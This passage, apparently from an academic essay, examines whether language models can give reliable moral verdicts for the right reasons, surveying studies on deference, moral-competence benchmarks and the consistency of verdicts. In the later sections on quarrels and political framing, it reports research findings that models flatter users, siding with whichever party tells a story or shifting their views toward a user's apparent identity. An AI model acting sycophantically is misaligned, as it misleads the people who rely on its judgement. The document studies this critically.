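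Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, observes that people already treat chatbots much as they treat speakers. They argue with a chatbot, accept its corrections and get annoyed when it is evasive, whereas nobody argues with a thermometer. His main concern is that people treat most AI outputs as testimony but dismiss those about the systems' own inner states. He says explicitly that he is describing how people treat these outputs, not what the outputs are, so Sparrow and his co-authors could accept the description and conclude that people are making a mistake.

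An imitating model's moral verdict is especially hard to treat as inherited testimony, because often nobody has given the testimony. Nobody wrote anything about Mia and the truck before a user described the scene. The model's output is closer to a forecast of what people would say, but such forecasts can still provide knowledge. A woman who knows her doctor well may correctly predict that the doctor would advise against a certain pill, and so learn that she shouldn't take it, without asking. She needs good reason to think that she can predict the doctor's advice and that the doctor knows about pills. Similarly, the user of an imitating model needs reason to think that both p and q are high for the kind of question he is asking. People in the slave-holding town could easily check q, but they would be very bad at estimating p for questions about slavery, because they would use their own verdicts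 to do it.

### Deferring to a machine

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers how far people should defer to AI systems that are more reliable than human experts, with examples mostly from medicine and finance. On one view, which he calls AI preemptionism, users should replace their own reasons with the system's output. The argument is that if the system has a better track record than the user, mixing the user's opinion into its answers will tend to make them worse.

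Lange thinks this goes too far. Since users can't see how the system reached its answer, they may assume that it has considered everything they know. They may also become trapped in a community whose errors the system reinforces. And a doctor who drops her own reasons for a diagnosis and accepts an unexplained output has no reasons left. He therefore prefers a "total evidence" view, on which the output counts heavily but is added to the user's own reasons. He thinks users should hold back from accepting the output if the question lies outside the system's validated area, if there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or if they know something that the system has plausibly not considered.

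The two views usually lead a user to accept the same answer. Suppose a system is right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, its user is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the system is right about 79 per cent of the time, so she should normally accept its answer. When they agree, they are right about 95 per cent of the time. Counting her own opinion wouldn't often change her answer, but it would help her see when to be less confident and look again. This benefit shrinks if she and the system learned from the same people, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

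It is hard to establish a model's track record in ethics because we can check moral verdicts only against other moral verdicts. A biopsy, by contrast, can show whether a system was right about an X-ray. Researchers can show that a model agrees with nearly everyone about simple cases like the truck, and it would be reasonable to call it validated for those, but it isn't clear what would validate it for euthanasia. However good its record, deferring to the model would raise the same doubts about moral worth as deferring to a friend.

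Lange's conditions also depend on the user's ability to apply them. For example, a planter might ask a model that imitates his town's moral judgements whether he may sell a child away from her mother. The model's answers match his neighbours' views, so he thinks it is reliable and sees no sign of bias. He has heard of abolitionists but doesn't regard them as comparable authorities. Only the last condition might stop him, because he heard the mother scream and the model has no record of that, but it would help only if he counted her scream as a reason not to sell.

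### Whose judgements?

When people disagree, there is no single value of p. If half a country thinks euthanasia is sometimes permissible and the other half thinks it never is, a model can match one half perfectly and the other not at all. A majority vote won't help much if each side takes its view from the same few sources, because the vote is then effectively between two or three judges rather than millions.

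Developers could train a model to imitate the people most likely to be right, but they would have to decide who those people are, and each side of a moral dispute would nominate its own. They could instead look for principles that people on both sides would accept as fair. That may be the best way to run a service that everybody uses, because it is objectionable for a company to impose its own view of euthanasia on a whole country. But a fair procedure can produce a false verdict. A model's summary of the disagreement and the main reasons on each side can be accurate, but the user still won't know whether euthanasia is wrong.

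Another problem is that most moral writing is about what people do, and people may think that machines should act differently. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested this with 1,002 adults in the United States. In their story, four miners are on a runaway train that will crash and kill them unless somebody diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. Each participant read one of four versions and answered two yes-or-no questions: whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should be done. The table gives the percentages who answered yes.

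| Whose action participants judged | Permissible | Should be done |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman who could divert the train | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| An advanced repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The same robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, in programming the robot to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The repairman and the robot did not differ reliably on either question. Approval fell when the story mentioned the engineers, most clearly on whether the train should be diverted. On that question, approval was 13.4 points lower for the engineers than for the robot whose makers the story left out (p = 0.001, where p here is the usual measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real difference). It was only 7.8 points lower for the engineers than for the repairman, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.058).

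Chen and Xie suggest that programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, or that people object to giving such decisions to machines at all. Participants' written comments offer some support for the second idea. Chen and Xie conclude that developers have to choose whether a system should follow the norms for a person in its situation, for a machine, or for people who build machines.

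Other research that they summarise shows a clearer difference in how people judge humans and machines. Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff found that when resources are scarce, people are more likely to want fairness put ahead of the greatest total benefit if an AI system is deciding than if a human is. Bertram Malle and colleagues found that people apply similar norms to humans and robots in many trolley-style cases, but blame a robot more than a human for doing nothing.

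A majority approved of diverting the train in all four versions, so a model that outputs the most common verdict would give the same answer whichever group it imitated. The choice of group would matter where opinion is more evenly divided, or if the model's answers were meant to reflect how many people held each view. The study used a single story, in one country, and didn't specify how the engineers programmed the robot. People might judge the engineers less severely for training it on examples of human judgement than for writing a rule telling it to sacrifice the miner.

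### Could a model correct the people it learned from?

A model can correct errors that are scattered among its sources, as the example of the 25 judges shows. Errors that nearly everyone shares are harder to correct, because the model has to depart from human verdicts where they are wrong, and something in its training has to make it more likely to depart from them there than elsewhere.

A model might correct its sources where they contradict themselves. The people in the slave-holding town condemn kidnapping, flogging and separating children from their parents when the victims are free. A model that had to find a few principles covering all their verdicts might drop the exception for enslaved people, because more of the verdicts are about free people. But a model that copies well will learn the exception. Training that rewards only matching the recorded verdicts therefore works against this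 correction. Developers would also have to reward consistency, which would make the model match those verdicts somewhat less closely.

Lu says that having an ethics of one's own includes revising one's moral framework when inconsistencies appear, and distinguishes this from merely adjusting one's outputs to earn rewards. Even a system that did revise its framework could revise it in the wrong direction. The town would be just as consistent if it allowed people to kidnap anybody. Its defenders could also deny any inconsistency by claiming that enslaved people were naturally suited to slavery or didn't feel separation as others did. These claims were false, but comparing the town's moral verdicts wouldn't reveal that. A model would need evidence about the people themselves, such as Frederick Douglass's account of his life, and training that let such evidence count against a much larger number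 of sermons and newspaper articles.

Some apparent contradictions aren't errors. In Chen and Xie's study, 89 people said both that somebody should divert the train and that doing so was impermissible. A program that removed inconsistencies would discard one of these answers. Chen and Xie suggest that these participants may have thought the duty to save four lives outweighed the rule against killing without cancelling it, and some philosophers hold the same view about tragic choices.

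A model might also extrapolate from past changes in moral opinion. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) presents a method for tracing how moral sentiment towards topics like slavery and democracy has changed in historical texts. *ProgressGym* (2024) proposes that AI systems should learn from centuries of moral change, so that they don't fix today's values in place. The project doesn't assume that history has moved in any particular direction, and its models of past centuries reflected the value trends of their times only to a limited degree. Even with better models, a trend is evidence of truth only if there is some reason to think that people were correcting mistakes. Opinion has sometimes become crueller, and a system that extended such a trend would have made things worse.

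Games provide the most impressive examples of a program surpassing the people it learned from. Lu describes how AlphaGo first learned Go with human guidance and then improved by playing against itself, until professional players began to study its moves. The rules of Go determine who wins, so when AlphaGo won games with a move everyone thought bad, it could discover that the move was good. A model has no final score from which to learn that the whole town is wrong about slavery, so this kind of self-play can't improve its moral judgements the way it improved AlphaGo's play.

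Correction also becomes harder if people start copying the model. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warns that a model trained at one time can make the values of that time harder to change, and recommends continually updating models with newer and broader data. But new data helps only if people are still forming their own opinions. If the townspeople ask the model about slavery and write down its answers, the next model will learn from those answers, and a thousand new letters will add little independent evidence. One letter from a woman who saw a child sold and thought it wrong would add more, unless the next round of training treated it as an error.

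## Do language models find the right reasons, or only the right verdicts?

A model's accuracy doesn't show why it gives the verdicts it does. Two models might both give the verdict that Mia was wrong to take the truck, one because Ben was using it and the other because words like "snatched" and "cried" usually turn up in descriptions of bad behaviour. Anyone who wants to rely on a model for cases nobody has judged needs to know which kind it is.

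In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), Julia Haas of Google DeepMind, Joshua May and their colleagues call for researchers to test moral competence, and not just moral performance, by checking whether models respond to the morally relevant facts. The UAB Reporter gives the example of a model that decides who gets an organ transplant. A hospital can't check the model's answers for every combination of patients in advance, so it needs some reason to think the model will respond to the right facts in new cases.

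### The facsimile problem

Haas and her colleagues name three obstacles to testing for competence. One is the facsimile problem, which Freire and colleagues explain as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Models have learned from most of the dilemmas that philosophers and psychologists have published, along with the commentary on them, so a good answer about the man on the footbridge may show only that the model has memorised one. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* puts the problem a little differently, as the possibility that a model imitates the form of moral reasoning but has no stable commitments. A model could lack such commitments even if it wasn't reproducing memorised answers, since it could reason well about a case it had never seen and argue just as well for the opposite verdict the next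 day.

Haas and her colleagues propose writing new questions that a model relying on surface features will get wrong. The UAB Reporter mentions one in which artificial insemination makes a father his child's half-brother, presumably because a couple has used sperm from the husband's own father. A model that had only learned to associate relatives and babies with incest might condemn the couple, though no relatives have slept together. Zelazo's strange animals served the same purpose in tests of children.

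A correct answer to a new question shows that the model didn't remember the answer. It may still have relied on the question's resemblance to thousands of old ones. People do this too, and Hills counts the ability to carry a reason over to a similar case as part of understanding, so whether the model understands depends on which resemblances it uses.

The second obstacle is moral multidimensionality. Many considerations bear on a moral question, and their effect depends on context. Lying to your husband is usually wrong, but not if you are planning his surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and her colleagues suggest writing each question with details that testers can swap, some morally relevant and some not. In the story of the truck, testers could change the truck's colour, which should not change the verdict, or let Ben finish with the truck before Mia picks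 it up, which should. They also recommend repeating questions in different wordings and formats, because *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" can alter a model's answers.

The remaining obstacle is pluralism. Moral norms vary between cultures, and better questions can't remove that variation, so the *Nature* paper suggests that testing models may eventually require an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Freire and colleagues stress that a single model can also answer from several incompatible moral points of view. Like a barrister's ability to argue for either party, this skill is real but doesn't show which view, if any, the model holds.

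### Blind ratings

Models' moral explanations do very well when people judge them without knowing where they came from. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) gave 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. Five of the acts were moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five were conventional ones, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair. The other was the answer the researchers had picked as the best from 68 students on an introductory philosophy course.

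For each pair, participants said which passage or writer was more intelligent, virtuous, fair and so on, or that they had no preference. On average, they chose GPT-4 as more intelligent in about three more of the ten pairs than they chose the student. They also agreed with GPT-4 in about two more pairs, and thought its passages more rational and trustworthy. They saw no difference in compassion. Only seven people guessed, without a hint, that a machine might have written some of the passages.

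The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, and asked them which one. A machine passes Alan Turing's test if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. GPT-4 failed by that standard, because 80 per cent of the participants identified its passage in more than half the pairs. Some may have recognised its passages by their word choice and greater length, or because they were better.

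These ratings can't show whether GPT-4 found the right reasons. Participants already accepted that armed robbery is wrong, so they were mostly comparing how well the passages explained that verdict. They couldn't tell whether the considerations in GPT-4's explanation had influenced its verdict. They would also have rated Dishaw's hedge fund manager highly for explaining why his plan was wrong. Aharoni and his colleagues raise a related worry, that models may produce what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which persuades people without regard for what is true.

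In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 did well against first-year students merely because the students wrote badly, but the study measured only perceived expertise.

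Style is a particular problem when comparing a model's moral advice with a philosopher's. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a 2023 pilot study in which researchers tried to reduce this problem by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies before it wrote its own advice on 20 of his dilemmas. This makes the comparison fairer. But if a model can pick up a philosopher's style from one example, thoughtful-sounding advice is weak evidence that the model has thought about the dilemma, and that evidence gets weaker as models write better.

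### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

Whoever writes a test question has usually already decided which facts matter. For example, "Mia pulled the truck out of Ben's hands and he cried" leaves out the weather, the snack and what the other children were doing. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) call the ability to pick out the relevant facts without this help "moral sensitivity". They treat it as one of five parts of moral competence. The others are weighing the facts, giving reasons why they matter, combining those reasons into a verdict, and noticing what else one would need to know.

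The researchers tested six models released between May 2024 and February 2025: GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first experiment used 12 cases from published collections. The models answered questions about all five parts of competence for each case, and 22 lay people did the same for three cases each. The researchers kept the best human answer to each case. Another 590 people then compared answers in pairs and chose the better one on each part.

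For the second experiment, the researchers wanted cases that could not have been in the models' training data. They took 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351 and had GPT-4o rewrite them, partly to remove morally loaded words. The finished stories mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details. For example, the story of the truck might describe the new paint on the nursery walls and mention in passing that Ben had the truck before the snack and Mia had it afterwards. A moral philosopher chose the best 12 stories. This time professional philosophers also answered, along with a new group of lay people, and 586 assessors compared the answers.

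| Part of competence | Published cases: models that beat lay people | New cases: models that did worse than lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out the relevant facts | GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 |
| Weighing them | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Giving reasons why they matter | GPT-4o | None |
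| Reaching a clear conclusion | Llama 3.3 | None |
| Noticing missing information | DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | None reported; Gemini 1.5 Flash did better |

No model did significantly worse than lay people on anything in the first experiment. In the second, three of the six did worse than people at picking out the relevant facts, including two that had done better in the first. Once the models had some facts, they were about as good as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions. Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests may greatly overestimate models' moral reasoning, because they leave out the step models do worst.

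The differences were fairly small, however. Kilov and colleagues analysed the choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers use for reward models. GPT-4o led by 0.33 at picking out facts in the published cases, which means that assessors would prefer its answer to the lay person's about 58 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the worst model, trailed by 0.35 in the new cases, so assessors would prefer its answer to the best of several human answers about 41 per cent of the time.

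It is also unclear what caused the drop, because the second set of cases was both new to the models and full of irrelevant detail. GPT-4o, which had rewritten the stories, was one of the models that did not fall behind, though this may be a coincidence. One could separate these two explanations by giving a model the same unpublished stories with and without the irrelevant details.

The philosophers did no better than lay people on any of the five parts. Perhaps training in moral philosophy doesn't help with everyday cases, or perhaps it does and the assessors, who were ordinary members of the public, couldn't see the difference. If they missed a real difference there, they may also have misjudged the models. Kilov and colleagues asked assessors much more precise questions than "which writer is more virtuous?", but they admit that style could still have influenced the answers. Their 12 stories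 also covered only dealings between individuals.

### What 69 evaluations measured

Researchers have seldom made models look for the relevant facts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. By their count, only one, a study by Hendrycks and colleagues using text-based adventure games, made models pick out what mattered from a raw stream of information. Snoswell and his co-authors think the researchers behind the other 68 did 99 per cent of the work for the models and tested them only on the last 1 per cent.

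All but one of the papers tested models' verdicts, and 52 compared these with a reference standard, such as the judgements of paid volunteers or experts. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematics questions would not be very good at mathematics because, as Kilov and colleagues point out, it would copy their mistakes, such as the common belief that dividing a number always makes it smaller.

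Only 33 papers asked for justifications, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. Three tested whether models can detect when a judgement requires more information. The clearest of these, ClarifyDelphi, came out of the work on Delphi and is about asking questions before judging.

None of the 69 papers investigated whether the justification a model gave had produced its verdict. This is a serious gap in the evidence for competence, because a model might reach its verdict from the word "snatched" and then write a good paragraph about Ben's claim to the truck. Snoswell and colleagues add that this matters in practice because justifications help people to cooperate. If a friend says she cancelled dinner because her son was ill, you can guess when she would cancel again. You can't make that kind of prediction from a justification that played no part in the decision.

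Snoswell and colleagues also want researchers to stop comparing verdicts with a supposed correct answer, since reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions. They would instead check that a model's verdicts stay within reasonable bounds, that it has adequate reasons for them, that it treats similar cases alike, and that its mistakes are understandable. This seems right for euthanasia. It would be too lenient for the truck case, which has a correct answer, though they allow for exceptions in extreme cases. Somebody also has to decide which verdicts are reasonable, and people in the slave-holding town would have set the bounds wrongly.

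### A dispute over mark schemes

MoReBench, a benchmark that Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, goes further than most in assessing models' reasons. For each of its 1,000 moral dilemmas, philosophers listed criteria that a good analysis should meet. The model being tested writes an analysis, and a second model judges whether that analysis meets each criterion. Strong models met only about 60 to 75 per cent of the criteria, weighted by importance.

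In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar (2026) attribute much of this result to the rubrics. Lazar also co-wrote the Kilov and Snoswell papers, so he is partly arguing against a pessimistic view he helped create. Zhu and Lazar point out that the philosophers had to list everything that might matter, while the models had to write an analysis, and a good analysis doesn't mention everything. They therefore gave the models the philosophers' task and measured how much of each philosopher's rubric the model's own rubric covered. The table shows the results for 100 dilemmas, as percentages of the philosophers' weighted criteria.

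| Model | Covered by its analysis | Covered by its own rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

These are some of the newest results on models' moral reasons, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 date from early 2026. They are good evidence that a model can score low on an analysis and still have the relevant moral information. Eleanor could not have produced such a list, because she knew only what Mary had told her about farming.

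But the small models at the bottom of the table did almost as well. Rubrics from Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, covered more of the philosophers' criteria than those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is far more capable at nearly everything else. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have enough moral knowledge. Another explanation is that some of MoReBench's criteria, such as listing the people a decision affects, apply to almost any dilemma, so a model could cover them with little reference to the case. The task also has no penalty for listing points that don't matter, whereas Kilov's second experiment required models to tell those apart from the points that do.

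Zhu and Lazar compared the philosophers' rubrics with those of 11 models on the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own. Even there, they counted 5,748 criteria that only the models had and 2,542 that only the philosophers had. Among these, the models more often mentioned deception (185 to 23) and respect for dignity (50 to 4), while the philosophers more often mentioned particular consequences, such as the effect on somebody's career (152 to 85), and general duties or rights (101 to 31). Nearly half of the models' extra criteria concerned practical wisdom or the framing of the analysis, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting steps to take. Zhu and Lazar accept that some philosophers would not count these as moral considerations at all. This suggests that the models were better at identifying what makes a good analysis than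 at identifying what was at stake for the people in the story.

Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should fit most good answers, not just one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark against this rule and proposed new wording for those that broke it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals. This process changed 44 per cent of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

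Some of the old criteria were unfair because they bundled several demands together, such as that a solution be both suitable and humane, so a model that made most of the point got no credit. But scores rose after two models made the mark scheme more general, which isn't surprising, especially as both were among the 13 models being scored. Suppose a philosopher's criterion for the truck was that an answer should mention that Ben was still playing with it. One of the two models might change this to "considers Ben's interests", which an answer could meet by saying that Ben was sad. More good answers would meet the new criterion, but they would no longer have to mention the fact that made the act wrong.

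After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. We can't learn much about how well either model reasons from a test on which they nearly tie. The scores may only show that both meet a minimum standard. Zhu and Lazar caution that their results concern tidy, structured dilemmas, and that a model could write excellent rubrics and still fail in a messier situation where it had to discover what mattered. They also note that nobody has asked people to write the analyses, so we don't know whether a score of 60 per cent is better or worse than a person would get. They don't claim to have shown that models give their verdicts for the right reasons.

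Some of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that researchers have reached different conclusions about what models can do because they built their benchmarks on different definitions of moral competence. Zhu and Lazar show that recent models can list most of what matters in a dilemma when asked. A model that can do this could still be worse than people at picking out what matters from a story, as Kilov and colleagues found models from a year or so earlier were.

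### Reconstructing an argument

A model that understands why an act is wrong should be able to see how reasons support a conclusion. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, using arguments from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. They gave a model a passage from one of the articles and either the premises or the conclusion of an argument, and the model had to recover the missing part.

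They scored answers with a measure called F1, which combines precision P, the share of the model's claims that are correct, with recall R, the share of the correct claims that the model found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If an argument has one conclusion and the model lists five, including the right one, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.2, so its F1 score is 0.33. Twelve models got average scores that sound poor, between 0.39 and 0.51.

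Kierans and colleagues then read the reasoning that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote before its answers, and found that the model often lost marks because of how it formatted them. It listed too many conclusions, or it split a claim such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two, and the judging model rejected both halves. So they ran further experiments with five newer models, from late 2025 and the first half of 2026. When they told the models how many premises to find, Claude Opus 4.5's score on questions about premises rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 0.49 to 0.67. A short explanation of what counts as an argument also helped most of the models.

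Format accounted for only part of the gap. When every model was given the same improved instructions, the average score rose modestly, from 0.51 to 0.58. Kierans and colleagues also report scores of 0.65 to 0.68, but they got these by choosing the best instructions for each model after seeing the results. They have no human scores for comparison, and their judging model agreed only moderately with a human marker. A low score on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can't follow a moral argument.

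The facsimile problem also affects this test of reasoning, so a high score would not be very good evidence that a model can reason. In another experiment, Kierans and colleagues removed the passage and left only the premises. This barely lowered the models' scores and often raised them, with GPT-5.1's score in one version rising from 0.54 to 0.68. They think the models had already learned these arguments, which are among the most famous in moral philosophy, and that the passage was a distraction. Sometimes a conclusion follows so clearly from the premises that a reader doesn't need the passage. But a model that has learned from hundreds of discussions of the experience machine, Robert Nozick's imaginary device for giving people any pleasures they like, could complete the argument without working anything out.

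### Could an interviewer dumbfound a model?

Haidt's interviews with students suggest a different test, in which an interviewer could challenge every reason a model gives and see whether its verdict changes. The story of the brother and sister would no longer work, because models have learned from years of commentary on it. The case of the husband and his father's sperm would work better, at least until people had discussed it widely.

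Haidt's students eventually admitted that they had run out of reasons, but a chatbot can nearly always produce more text, so interviewers would have to look for a different sign. A better one would be a reason that the story has already ruled out, such as a worry about secrecy when the whole family knows. This would suggest that the model was supplying reasons that usually go with verdicts of this kind, as some of Haidt's students apparently did.

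A change of verdict would be harder to interpret. A model that gives up its verdict after losing all its reasons may have based the verdict on them, or it may simply be agreeing with the interviewer, as training on people's preferences can teach it to do. The interviewer could test which explanation is right by sometimes making a bad objection, such as that Ben's playing with the truck can't matter because the truck was red. If the model withdrew its verdict on Mia as readily after that objection as after learning that Ben had finished with the truck, the verdict did not depend on the model's reasons.

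## Do models' verdicts stay the same when nothing moral has changed?

If a model's verdict on Mia depends on what she did to Ben, the verdict should stay the same under any change to the question that doesn't alter those facts. It shouldn't matter whether the question is in English or Polish, which child the story mentions first, or whether Mia's mother is asking. But the verdict should change if the facts that made the act wrong change.

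Consistent verdicts across rewordings mean little unless a model's verdicts also change when something morally relevant changes. Suppose a tester begins with "Mia pulled the truck out of Ben's hands while he was playing with it, and he cried," then rewords it as "Ben was playing with the truck, and he cried when Mia pulled it out of his hands." Both sentences report the same events, so a model should give both the same verdict. The tester then tries "Ben had finished with the truck and gone off to paint. Mia picked it up, and he cried when he saw her with it." Ben still cries, but now Mia has done nothing wrong. A model that labels whatever makes a child cry as wrong would pass the first test and fail the second, and so would a model that labels everything as wrong.

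Inconsistent verdicts can also have different causes. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so their answers to the same question can vary, and testers have to repeat it to measure how much of a change is noise. If the verdict moves towards what the asker wants to hear, the model may recognise the wrong but have learned to agree with the asker. It is a worse sign if a morally irrelevant detail reliably changes the verdict in a clear case where the asker has shown no preference.

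### Retelling a quarrel

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, said who was at fault: the writer, the other person, both or neither. Another model then rewrote each post in eleven ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the new versions and agreed that all of them kept the original conflict.

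Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. Most of that is noise, because the models' verdicts varied on 4 to 13 per cent of the posts even when the text stayed the same. Retelling the quarrel from another point of view changed 24.3 per cent of the verdicts. One retelling replaced "I" with "the main person", and the other kept the first person but dropped the forum's jargon.

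Noise can't explain a change that large. Point of view is sometimes morally relevant, though. People who tell their own story tend to leave out what makes them look bad, so a sensible reader may trust a first-person account a little less than a third-person one. But this wouldn't justify changing a verdict when the writer stops using the forum's slang.

The model's verdicts that flipped were mostly ones that were already uncertain, and those that blamed nobody flipped most often. These results therefore cast little doubt on verdicts about cases as simple as the truck. A model's verdict on snatching could be safe, in the sense of not easily being wrong, even if its verdict on a quarrel over a wedding guest list is not.

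The form of the question mattered even more. When the models had to answer in a fixed format, different arrangements of the instructions produced the same verdict only 67.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers also gave them the post without instructions, only 35.7 per cent of the verdicts matched under all three conditions. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the researchers chose equal numbers of posts for each kind of verdict, which gave them many close calls, and because a program had to sort the free replies into five categories. Two people who sorted a sample of these replies agreed only 66 per cent of the time.

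People are inconsistent too. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) that the order in which people saw trolley-style cases affected their verdicts, and that professional philosophers were no less susceptible than others. Few would conclude from this that those philosophers don't know murder is wrong.

### When the asker wants a particular answer

Some of the rewritten posts contained an extra sentence meant to sway the model. The models blamed the writer more when told that most people thought the writer had overreacted, or that this wasn't the first time. A previous occurrence is real evidence about the writer, so perhaps the models were right to consider it. They also often blamed the writer more when the writer insisted "I don't think I did anything wrong here", so they weren't simply agreeing with whoever was asking.

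Models seem to agree too readily with whichever side is telling the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite work by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which models given opposing accounts of a quarrel supported both sides in nearly half the cases. If Mia's mother learns from a chatbot that Mia was within her rights, and Ben's mother learns from the same chatbot that Mia wasn't, one of them has been misled.

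*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) helps distinguish politeness from ignorance. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged posts from the same kind of forum independently and also replied to them as if the writer were the user. The replies agreed with the writer or took no side more often than the independent judgements did. If a model blames the writer in its independent judgement but not in its reply, it has identified the fault, even if it lacks moral understanding in other ways.

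Participants in Solomon Asch's 1950s conformity experiments similarly went along with a group's obviously wrong answer about the length of a line roughly a third of the time. They did so much less often when they could write their answers privately. People conform for approval, and *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites evidence from Ethan Perez and colleagues that training on raters' preferences can make models more likely to agree with users.

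A model may agree with users because of what they say or because of who they seem to be, and political topics provide a way to separate the two causes. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on 450 neutral news items, each with evidence for both sides. In one item, stricter air-quality rules had increased investment in renewable energy but also raised manufacturers' costs. Some prompts described the user as a member of a political group, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", some included the user's opinion, and some did both. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

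The user's opinions and a label describing the user could each shift a model's comments, but the models most swayed by opinions weren't necessarily the most swayed by labels. The combined effect was usually smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Giving a model its own political persona changed its starting position but did little to stop it from shifting towards the user's position. A label contains no information about the user's view of air quality, so a model that shifts its comments in response to one is relying on a stereotype.

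Some of this tailoring to users' views may be harmless where reasonable people disagree. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) measured it by asking people how closely a model's explanations of topics such as abortion and taxes matched their own political views, and a reader may find her own view in a balanced explanation. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) is more worrying because it reports that social framing alone can also shift models' moral outputs in harmful directions. A model that called snatching wrong until a user claimed that everybody at the nursery approved of it would be a poor adviser, even if sycophancy alone explained the change.

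### Hitting, cheating and insulting a teacher

Someone who thinks hitting is worse than cheating, and cheating worse than insulting a teacher, should think hitting is worse than insulting a teacher. This property is called transitivity. If a model makes the first two judgements but picks the insult as worse than the hitting, its choices form a circle, and no set of wrongness scores for the acts could have produced them.

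In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 for transitivity. They wrote six sets of seven one-sentence wrongs, ranging from the most serious set to the least. Each wrong in a set violated a different value: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The models had to say which of two wrongs was morally worse for all 21 pairs in a set, with every pair presented in both orders, which gave 60 groups of 21 choices. The researchers recorded the probabilities each model gave to "1" and "2" as the first token of its reply, rather than sampling answers.

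The more probable answers all fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 groups. Those answers all had a probability of at least 0.9 in only eight of the 36, six of them from GPT-5.2. The researchers also considered whether a model might have several rankings and draw one at random each time. If such a model always picks hitting over cheating and cheating over the insult, every ranking it draws must put hitting above the insult, so it must always pick hitting over the insult too. Only 13 groups passed this test.

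Wasson and colleagues conclude that only GPT-5.2 came close to having the structure that moral competence requires. But 36 out of 60 is much better than chance. Choices made by coin toss for each of the 21 pairs would fit a ranking only about once in 416 attempts. Something was influencing the models' choices in an orderly way, but it needn't have been wrongness, since the choices of a model that always picked the longer sentence would also fit a ranking.

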